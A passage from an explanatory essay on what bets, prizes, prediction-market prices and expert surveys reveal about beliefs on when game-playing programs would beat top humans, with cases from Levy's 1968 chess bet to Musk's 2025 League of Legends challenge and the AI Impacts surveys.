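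Ramsey's own solution to the problem of money was more elaborate. He first looked for a proposition that the person considered as likely as not and didn't care about for its own sake, such as the result of a coin toss. Choices between gambles on that proposition show how much the person values different outcomes. Suppose that someone values outcomes A, B and C at 4, 10 and 2, and is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that gives B if a program wins and C if it doesn't. Their belief in a program win must then be

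(4 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 25%

This method accounts for differences in how much people value money, but it requires many consistent choices from one person, and a public bet provides only one.

### What the other side may know

An offer to bet is also evidence. Suppose Anna thinks a program has a 30% chance of winning, and a stranger offers to let her bet on it at odds that imply a 25% chance. She suspects that one in four people who might make such an offer already know how the match will end, and that they would make it only if the program were going to lose. Once she takes the offer into account, her estimate falls to about 24%, so she refuses.

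Ramsey noticed that proposing a bet can change a person's opinion. The philosophers Richard Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb consider this harmless, because the person's willingness to bet still matches their belief after the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the bet was meant to measure the belief held before the offer. They also describe a bookmaker who reveals which side a customer must take only after the customer agrees to the odds. The offer doesn't change the customer's estimate, since the bookmaker might know something that favors either side, but a sensible customer would still refuse.

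*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that private information alone gives rational, risk-averse people no reason to trade if three conditions hold. The people have already made every trade that would benefit them all, they agree on how to interpret new information, and it is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

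Their numerical example works well as a bet on a match. Anna will win $1 from Ben if the program wins and pay him $1 if it loses. A secret test of the program has five possible results, and both of them know how likely each combination of test result and winner is:

| Test result | Program wins | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

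Anna learns only whether the result is in the group 1–2, 3–4, or 5. Ben learns only whether it is in the group 1, 2–3, or 4–5. Suppose the result is 3. Anna knows that it is 3 or 4, so she thinks the program has a two-thirds chance. Ben knows that it is 2 or 3, so he thinks the human has a two-thirds chance. If neither reasons any further, they will bet against each other.

But Ben would refuse if he saw a 1, because the program would then be a strong favourite. So if Anna learns that the result is 1 or 2 and Ben is willing to bet, she can conclude that it is 2. That favours the human, so she should refuse, as she should after a 5. Similarly, Ben should refuse when he learns that the result is 4 or 5, because Anna would accept only after a 4, which favours the program.

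Both might now accept only after a 3, when the match is even. Anna therefore expects to gain nothing from the bet, and she will refuse it if she dislikes risk even slightly. Milgrom and Stokey note that the economist Milton Harris called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

People do bet, so at least one of the conditions must fail in practice. Often people have had no earlier chance to bet on the question, and they may have started with different opinions. They may also interpret the same evidence differently. Before the 2015 Arimaa match, one person could have read Sharp's 28–2 record against human volunteers as a sign that it would win the prize, and another as a sign that the volunteers were weak. Or one bettor may have overlooked what the other's willingness to bet implies. A bet between two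 careful people therefore suggests that they still disagreed after each learned of the other's view, which makes the bet better evidence of their basic views than of any secret knowledge.

### Who ends up betting

Even an accurate measure of two bettors' beliefs may be poor evidence of what experts in general believe. Suppose that 99 out of 100 experts think a program has a 10% chance of winning within ten years, and one thinks the chance is 60%. That one expert offers an even bet on the program, and any of the others would take it. The bet's implied probability is 50%, but the experts' average estimate is 10.5%.

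Two people will bet only if the probability implied by the odds lies between their beliefs and they disagree enough to make the bet worth the trouble. Someone staking £100 to win £300 expects to gain £8 if they believe the probability of winning is 27%, and £60 if they believe it is 40%. If agreeing on the rules takes an hour, only the second person is likely to bet. Bettors therefore tend to hold extreme opinions, while people near the middle, who may be the best informed, stay out.

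People who bet in public tend to have spare money, enjoy risk or attention, and have no moral objection to gambling. A survey avoids much of this selection because it can include people who would never bet, but respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly.

### From a market price to the average belief

Many more people can take part in a prediction market. They trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and people commonly read the price as the event's probability. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) asked what the price shows about the traders' average belief.

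His model assumes that traders care only about expected gain, that each is too small to affect the price, and that each has a fixed budget unrelated to their belief. Anyone who thinks the event is likelier than the price suggests spends the whole budget on contracts for it, and everyone else spends theirs on contracts against it. The market balances when the share of money on the event equals the price of its contract:

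price = share of traders whose belief is above the price

At a price of 0.30, 30% of traders must therefore have beliefs above 0.30, and 70% must have beliefs below it. The average is lowest if the doubters all believe 0 and the others barely exceed 0.30, which gives 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09. It is highest if the doubters are just below 0.30 and the others are certain, which gives 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.51. In general, the average belief lies between the square of the price and twice the price minus its square:

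| Price | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Letting traders learn from the price doesn't necessarily narrow these bounds. Manski shows that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs towards it without crossing it.

A market price can differ from traders' average belief by enough to change a forecast. Suppose traders' estimates of the chance that a program will win within ten years are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, averaging 10%. In Manski's model, the price would be about 17%, because the optimists' bets push it up. If the chance of a win is the same every year, 17% within ten years implies a median wait of 38 years, compared with 66 years for 10%.

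Manski's bounds depend on traders betting their whole budgets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, give conditions under which the price equals the average belief. One such case is logarithmic utility, if the average is weighted by traders' budgets. Traders with this utility bet more the further their beliefs are from the price, so the price reflects how strongly they disagree with it as well as how many are on each side. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also find that prices are usually close to the average belief under a broad range of other assumptions. Manski's bounds are therefore best read as the worst case, and a typical market is probably much more informative.

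Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) raised a different objection, that supporters of these markets had never claimed the price was the average belief. They claimed that it predicts events well, perhaps better than anything else, and Manski offered no better way to combine people's information. This is a fair defence of markets as forecasting tools, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what experts believed, since a price could predict well while differing from what most traders thought.

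### The case for betting anyway

The economists Robin Hanson, Bryan Caplan and Alex Tabarrok have argued that people should bet on their disagreements much more often. Hanson has proposed betting markets on scientific questions, so that people would profit from being right rather than persuasive or prominent. Tabarrok has compared a bet to a tax on careless talk. Caplan has made many public bets and regards them as a way to hold commentators to what they say.

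The argument for betting doesn't depend on bets revealing exact probabilities. The realistic alternative is usually a vague prediction with no money at stake, such as "programs won't master this game for a long time". To turn this into a bet, both sides must agree on a deadline, a format and odds. They may find they agree on how strong programs will be and disagree only on whether a champion will accept a match. Someone who has to put up money may also check the evidence first, or quietly drop a confident claim.

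A £100 bet deters bluffing unevenly, because the sum means little to a rich commentator and a lot to a student. Refusing to bet is also weak evidence of bluffing, since a sincere person may dislike risk, distrust the other side or have better uses for the money over the next ten years. Stating a probability alongside the bet would remove some of the ambiguity. If Anna accepts odds that require only a 25% chance of winning to break even, and says she thinks her chance is 60%, she risks her reputation on that estimate as well as her money on the bet.

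We can learn more from a long record of bets than from any single one. Someone guessing at random would still win at least eight of ten even bets about 5% of the time. But few people will ever settle that many bets on programs, because the bets have ten-year deadlines and top humans are still ahead in only a few games.

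## Bets and prizes on programs beating top humans

Several people have publicly put money on when programs would beat human players, and enough is known about the terms to work out what the stakes imply. Both sides could lose money in David Levy's bet on chess and John Tromp's bet on Go. Three other offers were one-sided prizes, and Elon Musk's recent challenge over League of Legends involved no money.

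### Levy's bet on chess

In August 1968 Levy, then the Scottish champion, attended an AI conference in Edinburgh. At a cocktail party there he beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher from Stanford, in a friendly game. Levy and Newborn (1982) recall in *The Levy Bet* that McCarthy predicted a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years, and that Levy offered to bet him £500 he was wrong. McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, each took half of the bet.

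Levy risked £500 to win £500, so he must have thought a program had at most a 50% chance of beating him in a match by August 1978, and McCarthy and Michie must have thought it had at least a 50% chance. Levy later said he was earning £895 a year at the time, so he had staked more than half a year's pay. If his wealth was about one year's salary and he had logarithmic utility, he should have accepted only if he was at least 65% sure of winning. A young man with a career ahead of him may have felt richer than that, so the minimum confidence he needed was probably between 50% and 65%.

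Two more researchers, Seymour Papert and Ed Kozdrowicki, later joined the bet against Levy. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence* gives the final stake as £1,000, while Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reports that the stake more than doubled. In 1973 Levy wrote that he would clearly win, and would still win if the bet ran longer. This prediction is better evidence of his beliefs than the stakes are, although he had a reason to sound confident.

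In the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, Levy says he saw no point in playing a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. He won several short matches in 1977 and 1978, then played Chess 4.7, running on a mainframe, in Toronto in late August 1978. Chesspedia gives the score as 3½–1½ to Levy, and JewAge's *David Levy* gives it as 4½–1½. The first is more likely, because Chessprogramming wiki lists a draw, two wins and a loss for Levy in the first four games, and a win in the fifth would have decided a six-game match. The program played a little better than the score suggests, since it reached a winning position in the game that Levy drew.

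In a February 1979 letter to a computer-chess newsletter, Levy wrote that three of his opponents, Michie, McCarthy and Papert, had paid promptly, but that the fourth, Kozdrowicki, had not paid and had given no satisfactory answer to his calls and letters. One default among four academics suggests that bettors should allow for the risk of non-payment even when their opponents are reputable.

Deep Thought became the first program to win a match against Levy in 1989, beating him 4–0 about 11 years after the deadline. Before then, Levy had won a second, five-year bet by beating the program Cray Blitz in 1984, and had then offered a prize to the first team to beat him. He did not play the best program every year, so one might have been able to beat him somewhat earlier, but the win that McCarthy bet would come within ten years took about twenty.

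Levy also bet on how well programs could play the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. In 1974 he bet the programmers of CHAOS $100 that they couldn't make a program play it perfectly within a year. They paid him the next year and admitted that they had not been able to start. In 1977 he made a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the developers of the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against Arlazarov's case of vodka, and lost about a year later.

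These two bets were about what a particular team would do, as well as how hard the problem was. Levy's claims also helped bring about the progress he doubted. Ken Thompson, who wrote Belle, heard him say in 1974 that computers would never master this endgame. Thompson worked out that a program could look up the right move in a table, and he spent about ten years on endgames.

### Tromp and Cook's bet on Go

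In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer who worked on computer Go, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan, the lowest of the amateur dan grades. Tromp doubted that people would give such optimistic answers "if they had to back it up with, say, a $1000 bet". He also offered to bet that he would not lose a ten-game match to a program before 2011, according to computer-go.info, and Cook accepted. If both put up $1,000, as seems likely, Cook must have thought a program had at least an even chance of beating Tromp by then, and Tromp must have thought the chance was no better than even.

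Past progress favoured Cook. Tromp was a Dutch 1 kyu, and the handicap games of 1997 put the best program at about 6 kyu. At the usual rate of one stone a year, programs would have caught up with him by about 2002. computer-go.info estimates that the best programs of 1997 were already around 1 kyu, the same as Tromp. But a person who studies a program can gain many stones against it, and Tromp would have time to do so before a long match.

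By 2010 he had also improved to a strong European 2 dan, about two grades above his level when he made the bet. Someone who bets on their own results can win because programs improve slowly or because the bettor improves quickly.

The original terms allowed any program on any hardware that Cook could bring to the playing site. As the match approached, the two bettors agreed to limit the hardware's value to $5,000. In a further compromise, Cook had to use a computer in the room for the first two games but could use a remote one for the rest. They also replaced the ten games with a match of up to seven, at 90 minutes each plus overtime. None of these changes clearly favoured either side, but they show how much the bettors had left unsettled when they made the bet 13 years earlier.

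The match took place in London at the end of December 2010. Tromp won 4–0 against Many Faces of Go, a program by David Fotland, who had also written the Arimaa program Bomb. Most observers had expected Tromp to win. In a poll in *The Shodan Go Bet* (2010), a discussion on a Go forum, 22 of 36 voters chose him and seven chose the computer.

However, Many Faces was probably not the best program. Zen had reached 3 dan on the KGS server in 2009, which, according to computer-go.info, implied that it should be able to beat Tromp, but Zen's developer chose not to take part. A program that could beat the Tromp of 1997 therefore probably existed before the deadline, and it may have been able to beat the Tromp of 2010 too. Cook lost at least partly because he couldn't enter the best program.

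Zen did play Tromp in January 2012, in a best-of-five match on KGS announced in American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). This time 24 of 39 forum voters expected the program to win, and 13 of them guessed the exact score. Zen won 3–1, according to participants in *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012). The match is weak evidence that Zen was better, because a program only as strong as Tromp would win by at least that margin 31% of the time. Still, the same result 13 months earlier would have won Cook the bet.

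Cook and McCarthy both lost, but Cook's error was far smaller. If he thought a program had exactly a 50% chance of winning by the end of 2010, that was his median date, and a program won about one year later. The result of a bet doesn't show how close the loser's forecast was, so a record of wins and losses can make a good forecaster look as bad as a poor one.

### The Ing prize

The Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki set up a foundation to promote Go, and it offered much more prize money than anyone else. The program that won the foundation's Ing Cup each year could keep playing for prizes at smaller and smaller handicaps until it lost.

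Smart Games, Fotland's website, lists the prizes in New Taiwan dollars. It counts handicaps in extra moves, so "ten moves" corresponds to eleven stones.

| Handicap | Prize (NT$) | Won by |
|---|---|---|
| 16 moves | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 14 moves | 150,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 12 moves | 200,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 10 moves | 250,000 | Handtalk, 1997 |
| 8 moves | 400,000 | nobody |
| 7 to 4 moves | 550,000 to 1,000,000 | nobody |
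| 3 to 1 moves | 2,000,000 to 10,000,000 | nobody |
| first move only | 20,000,000 | nobody |
| none | 40,000,000 | nobody |

To win the top prize, worth more than US$1 million, a program had to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match by the end of 2000. A program that could do this would also have won all the smaller prizes, so after 1997 the foundation was offering NT$80.5 million in total. It paid out only NT$700,000 over the life of the contest.

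The foundation's beliefs are hard to infer from the size of the prize. If it thought there was a 1% chance that a program would win all the remaining prize money, the expected cost would have been NT$805,000, about three times the NT$260,000 that it gave each year to the best three programs in the main tournament. A sponsor on a careful budget would probably have made such an offer only if the chance seemed well below 1% or the publicity was very valuable. But Ing wanted to promote Go, and a program that could beat a professional might have served that purpose too.

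Other people's comments about the prize are more informative than its size. *1998 Ing Computer Goe Cup* (computer-go.info, 1998), a press page for that year's tournament, advertised the million-dollar prize but added that there was "little prospect" of a program becoming strong enough for at least ten years, when the offer had only two years left. A prize that almost nobody expects to be paid is cheap advertising, so a larger sum may show only that the sponsor felt safe in promising it.

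The last chance to win the top prize came in November 2000. The winning program, Wulu, lost all three games against local youngsters even though it received nine handicap stones, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships* (2000). AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in March 2016 would have been enough to win a best-of-seven match, so a program met the standard about 15 years after the deadline.

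The smaller prizes were still useful because they gave programmers achievable goals and measured the gap in most years. Someone looking only at the top prize would have learned nothing from the contest until that prize expired.

### Freeling's challenge at Havannah

Christian Freeling, a Dutch board game designer, bet on a game he had invented, Havannah. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons. A player wins by connecting two corners or three sides of the board, or by making a ring. In 2002 Freeling claimed in an open letter to the magazine *Abstract Games* that no program would beat him even once in ten games within ten years. They would play on a board with ten cells on each side, or 271 in all. He offered €1,000 to anyone who proved him wrong.

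Freeling would receive nothing if he was right, so this was a one-sided prize, and his stake puts no firm limit on his belief. The terms show how large he expected the gap to be, though. If a program wins each game with probability q, its chance of winning at least one game in ten is

1 − (1 − q)^10

This reaches 50% when q is 6.7%, which corresponds to a gap of about 458 rating points. If Freeling thought there was a 10% chance he would have to pay, he must have expected the best program of 2012 to be about 790 points behind him.

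For several years nobody took up the challenge. Then programmers began using Monte Carlo tree search, which had worked well in Go, and three programs, Castro, Lajkonik and Wanderer, entered. They played Freeling from 15 to 19 October 2012. His own website, MindSports, reports that he won seven games and lost three, so he had to pay. Strictly, the ten years from the summer of 2002 had just run out, but Freeling accepted the result.

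Freeling lost the challenge even though the programs were probably weaker than he was. A score of 7–3 corresponds to a gap of about 147 rating points in his favour, with a 95% interval from −73 to +367. In the Arimaa contest, a program needed a lead of about 154 points for an even chance of winning the prize. The strength required of a program differed between the two formats by more than 600 points, or over a decade of progress at the usual rate in chess. A reader who knew only that programs had "won the Havannah challenge" in 2012 and "won the Arimaa challenge" in 2015 would get the wrong idea of how they compared with people.

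Freeling changed his mind after the match. He wrote on MindSports that "no abstract strategy game seems safe from being overtaken by AI". He reached this view before AlphaGo, when programs were still losing most of their games against him.

### Syed's prize and Fotland's attempt

Omar Syed announced his $10,000 Arimaa prize in November 2002, and the program Sharp won it almost five years before it was due to expire. As with the Ing and Havannah prizes, we can't use the sum alone to put a limit on how likely the sponsor thought a program was to win.

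Fotland told PRWeb in 2004 that he had tried to win because he expected to succeed, since the game was new and nobody was good at it yet, "not because Arimaa was easy". By his account, Bomb was at least as strong as any person for a time. Then people improved quickly and developed strategic ideas that were hard to program, and Syed beat Bomb 8–0 in February 2004.

Fotland's effort therefore suggests that he saw a worthwhile chance of beating the novices of 2003 and 2004. It does not show that he expected programs to beat experienced players soon, and his argument implied that his chances would get worse if he waited. He may well have been right, because the match took place 15 months after Syed announced the prize, which gave people time to improve. An earlier match might have had a different result.

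The prize money can't have been much of an incentive. More than 20 people were working on programs when Bomb played its match. If one of them had been certain to win and all had equal chances, each could have expected to win $500 on average, which would hardly pay for months of programming. Most of them presumably had other reasons. Fotland stopped working on Bomb after 2005, perhaps because he thought his chances were now poor or because he preferred to work on Go.

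Syed also reportedly promised $20,000 for a win in the first year. That figure is hard to confirm, but *The Arimaa Challenge* says the prize was at least $10,000 and could be higher. If the publicity was worth the same to him at either amount, doubling the prize would halve the highest chance of losing he could accept. The promise would suggest that he thought an early win by a program was unlikely, a bold view if Fotland was right that people were weakest in the first year. But Syed may also have been willing to pay more to attract good programmers quickly.

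He had more control over the result than most sponsors do, since he could choose himself as the human player. He gave Bomb an extra piece in the last game, but this doesn't show he was confident of keeping the prize money, because he had already won the match.

Arimaa players may have made side bets, which would be better evidence of belief than the prize because someone would have taken each side. The only sign of one seems to be the 2015 blog post that blamed a side bet for a supposed annulment of Sharp's win. The post was wrong about the annulment, so it is poor evidence that the bet existed, and it gives no odds to infer beliefs from.

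### Musk's challenge to T1

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, co-sponsored the match between Syed and Bomb in 2004. On 25 November 2025, Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his AI company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026.

His conditions removed several advantages that programs had in earlier matches. Grok would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with eyesight no better than a person's. It would also have to learn the game by reading and experimenting, without training data made for it, according to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025).

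Musk also promised to limit Grok's reactions and clicking speed to human levels. Sheep Esports describes the limit as average human ability, but International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes it as no faster than a professional. Professionals react faster than most people, so the two sides would have to agree on the limit before a fair match.

T1, the reigning world champions from South Korea, replied on social media, "We are ready. Are you?" Their best-known player, Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), told reporters in Seoul that December that he believed T1 could win. He later appeared on Korean television with Lee Sedol, who was less confident. According to NOWnews, Lee Sedol warned that, unlike a person, a program has no reaction delay, so a match without limits would be extremely dangerous for Faker. Faker answered that the two sides would agree on a limit, because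 a program that could dodge everything instantly would make the contest meaningless.

Past matches support Lee's concern. After OpenAI Five beat OG at Dota 2 in 2019, OG's captain, Johan Sundstein, complained that the program had repeatedly beaten his reflexes. Its average reaction time was only slightly shorter than a typical person's. A limit on average speed may therefore not be enough, because a program can react at the permitted speed every time, while people get tired or distracted.

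Musk's challenge is weaker evidence of belief than a bet would be. Someone who risks nothing would accept a bet even with no chance of winning. Musk loses no money if Grok loses or never plays, and the challenge gave him same-day publicity for xAI and a chance to recruit. He does risk some embarrassment, but few people remember a match that never took place. The challenge shows that he wanted people to think Grok might win, which he could want whether he gave it a 5% or a 95% chance.

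T1 had little to lose by accepting, because a famous team attracts attention whatever happens. Faker's statement that T1 "can" win is also consistent with almost any probability above zero. A bet with equal stakes, held by a third party and forfeited by whichever side failed to appear, would have revealed much more about what both sides believed.

Traders bet on the question in Polymarket's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?*, a contract that pays out if Grok beats T1 in an official match by the end of the year. If no match takes place, it counts as a loss for Grok. PolyPulse's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?* showed a price of 11.5% in mid-March 2026, which had fallen to 3% by late August.

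That price combines two chances:

price ≈ chance that the match takes place × chance that Grok wins it

If traders thought Grok would have an even chance of winning, the March price would imply a 23% chance of a match taking place, and the August price a 6% chance. Their opinion of Grok's strength may therefore not have changed. The organisers had set no date by April, and Riot Games, which publishes League of Legends, had not commented.

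The delay in payment also makes a price this low hard to interpret. In late August a trader could pay 97 cents for a contract that would return a dollar in about four months if Grok didn't win. If the same money could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a price of almost 2% for a Grok win would be reasonable even if everyone was certain there would be no match. The market was also small, with 166 traders by June and about $78,500 in trades by August.

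As of early October 2026, no match seems to have been played and no date confirmed. The challenge remains open because the deadline is almost three months away.

### Whose strength was at stake

McCarthy bet that a program would beat Levy, not the world champion. Cook needed a program that could beat a 2-dan amateur, who would lose heavily to a professional. For each game, the table compares the date a program met the bet's standard with the date of the first credible win over top humans.

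| Case | Human opponent | Deadline | Standard met | Compared with deadline | First credible win over top humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1968 | Levy | August 1978 | 1989 | 11 years late | 1997 |
| Tromp and Cook, 1997 | Tromp | end of 2010 | January 2012 | 1 year late | 2016 |
| Ing's top prize | a top professional | end of 2000 | March 2016 | 15 years late | 2016 |
| Freeling, 2002 | Freeling (one win in ten) | 2012 | October 2012 | about on time | unclear |
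| Syed, 2002 | chosen defenders | end of 2019 | April 2015 | almost 5 years early | 2015 |

Chess programs beat Kasparov eight years after they beat Levy, but Go programs beat Lee Sedol only four years after they beat Tromp. A bet about an ordinary expert therefore cannot be turned into a forecast about top humans by adding a fixed number of years.

People have good reasons to bet on their own games, because they know how strong they are and can promise to turn up. In the market on Musk's challenge, by contrast, most of the uncertainty seems to be about whether the match will happen.

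The human side made the first offer in every case in the table. Levy, Tromp and Freeling bet on themselves, and Syed and Ing offered prizes they expected to go unclaimed for some time. People who thought programs would win soon rarely made the first offer, so these cases are better evidence of what confident players and sponsors believed than of what AI researchers in general believed.

They are also the cases people remembered. Levy became president of the computer-chess association and wrote about his bet, while Freeling and Syed kept records of their challenges on their own websites. Bets between unknown programmers, or bets that both sides quietly dropped, would have left much less evidence. Five cases, with errors ranging from 15 years late to almost five years early, are too few to reliably estimate how far off experts' dates usually are, or even in which direction.

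Many predictions never became bets. On the day Zen beat Tromp in January 2012, a member of the Go forum wrote that he was sure no computer would beat him for the next 20 years. Another member pointed to the result and asked if he was offering a bet. They don't seem to have made one, so the prediction isn't in any list of lost bets, even though AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four years later.

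## What surveys and prediction markets add

Surveys can include experts with moderate views who would never bet, and can collect a range of dates instead of a single deadline. However, respondents lose nothing if they are wrong.

### Who answered, and what they estimated

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her collaborators have surveyed AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) covers the first survey, which invited authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts describes the next two in *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). It published the fourth in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the figures. The last column shows when respondents, taken together, saw an even chance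 of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Answers collected | Number | Response rate | Even chance for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 used) | 10% | 2042 |

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, including several games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in 2022 and 2023, which was almost the same as in 2016. Respondents estimated when a task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to, and were told to ignore whether any lab would. A bet on a match, by contrast, also depends on somebody building the program and a champion agreeing to play.

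Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median date is where the average curve reaches 50%. This method measures the average belief directly, whereas under Manski's assumptions a market price only bounds it.

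The two versions of the question produce different answers, though they should produce the same one. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for dates put an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task 17 years away, while the answers of people who were given fixed periods and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The 2016 survey found such differences in all its questions about dates, so the game forecasts depend partly on the share of people who answered each version.

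An even larger inconsistency appeared when the researchers asked some people when machines would be able to do all tasks and others when machines would be able to do all occupations. The median dates in 2023 were 2047 and 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. If the two events are the same, a bookmaker could have made money by betting with both groups at their own odds. Nobody has a financial reason to find such contradictions in a survey. Participants in 2023 received $50 whatever they answered, and the questionnaire took about 16 minutes.

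### The game milestones of 2016

Between 24 and 44 people judged each of the eight game milestones in the 2016 survey. The dates below count from the end of May 2016, about two and a half months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

| Milestone | Answers | Median wait in years | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 39 | 3.0 | mid-2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 37 | 3.6 | start of 2020 |
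| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 24 | 6.0 | mid-2022 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 33 | 6.6 | start of 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 38 | 8.8 | early 2025 |
| Explain a program's moves to a layperson in any game it plays well | 38 | 10.2 | August 2026 |
| Match a novice at a random new computer game within 10 minutes | 44 | 12.4 | late 2028 |
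| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 42 | 17.6 | start of 2034 |

These are small samples. If 24 people split evenly on whether a milestone will come within six years, the share of all such researchers who expect it by then could be from 31% to 69%. In 2023 about 250 people judged each task, which narrows that range to 44% to 56%.

Grace and colleagues pointed out that many of their milestones had median dates within ten years, so the forecasts could later be used to test how reliable experts are. Those ten years ended in mid-2026.

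The poker forecast was close, since Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019, about half a year before the median date. But no program has entered the World Series of Poker, and luck matters a great deal in its tournaments. An amateur won the main event in 2003, so a program could play "well enough to win" without being better than everyone else.

The forecast for Atari was about five years too late. In March 2020 DeepMind announced Agent57, a program that beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard collection. Atari published many more games, but researchers normally mean this collection when they refer to Atari games.

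The 20-minute limit in the other Atari question makes it much harder. According to the survey's explanation, an earlier program outperformed professional testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. In 2021, the program EfficientZero reached roughly human scores on about half of a 26-game collection after two hours of play. That is still six times the practice the question allowed, and nobody seems to have met the question's standard within the 20-minute limit by the start of 2023.

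Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, has a yearly programming contest. Researchers expected beating its best players to be the first of the eight milestones reached, but no program seems to have done so by mid-2019. The contest mostly attracted small university teams. A large lab might have managed it within a year, which would make the task feasible under the survey's definition and the forecast right. Because a successful program proves that a task is feasible, but a lack of attempts doesn't prove that it isn't, it is easier to show that a forecast was too late than that it was too early.

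The Go milestone is still open. Unlike AlphaGo's achievement, it limits how much a program can practice. The question included an estimate that AlphaGo had played a hundred million games against itself and Lee Sedol about 50,000 games in his life, a ratio of 2,000 to one.

### How the wording decides the StarCraft result

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players in October 2019. If that counts as reaching the milestone, it happened almost three years before the median forecast of mid-2022.

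In the full question, as printed in the later surveys, a program had to beat the best human players at least half the time when given only a video of the screen. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), reporting on a separate survey from 2019 in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judged that AlphaStar had come close but had not beaten the very best. AlphaStar was in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, a group of roughly 1,000.

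They also described AlphaStar as using video input, which is too generous. AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map, but the game sent it a list of the units in view and their properties, so it didn't have to recognise units in a picture. As far as is publicly known, no program has beaten the best players from video alone, so the forecast, read in full, was at least four years too early.

A reader of the 2016 survey might not notice the difference, because its printed description of the StarCraft milestone breaks off after "at least 50", omitting the rest of the sentence and the requirement for video. This is probably a typesetting error, since scientists often write papers in LaTeX, which ignores the rest of a line after a percent sign. The respondents probably saw the complete question.

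The same problem affects any count of early and late milestones. Five of the eight have a median date that has passed and a reasonably clear result:

| Milestone | Strict reading | Looser reading |
|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | later than forecast | later than forecast |
| Poker | half a year earlier | half a year earlier |
| StarCraft II | later than forecast | almost three years earlier |
| Half of Atari games | later than forecast | about a year earlier |
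| All Atari games | five years earlier | five years earlier |

On the strict reading, two of the five milestones came before their median dates. On the looser reading, which accepts AlphaStar's ranking and two hours of Atari practice, four did. Even four is weak evidence of bias, because if each milestone independently had an even chance of coming before its median date, at least four would do so 19% of the time.

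The median forecast date for the question about explaining moves passed in August 2026 without a clear result. A language model can write an explanation that sounds complete to a layperson but may have little to do with how the game program chose its move.

### Why later surveys can't simply update the dates

Grace and colleagues kept the old milestones in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, including any they thought programs had already reached. They asked respondents how many years remained and fitted the answers with curves that allow only positive waiting times, so a milestone that programs have already reached still gets a median date in the future.

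By October 2023, the 2016 median dates for four of the eight game milestones had passed, so their new dates had to be later, whatever the respondents believed. Of the 18 tasks that the researchers compared with 2016, the forecast dates moved later for 15 and earlier for three. That could mean that the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic, but some of the change may come from respondents having to give future dates.

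Researchers ranked the games in almost the same order in 2016 and 2023: Angry Birds first, then poker, StarCraft and the two Atari milestones, with Go last. Only explaining moves and learning a random new game swapped places. In 2023, researchers still expected all eight milestones fairly soon. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), lists the six tasks with median dates more than ten years away, and none is a game.

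ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, but the game forecasts changed little. Among respondents given the fixed-probability version of the questions, forecasts for the eight game milestones shifted no more than chance could explain. The new language models seem to have changed researchers' minds about general ability much more than about games.

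### Go forecasts before AlphaGo

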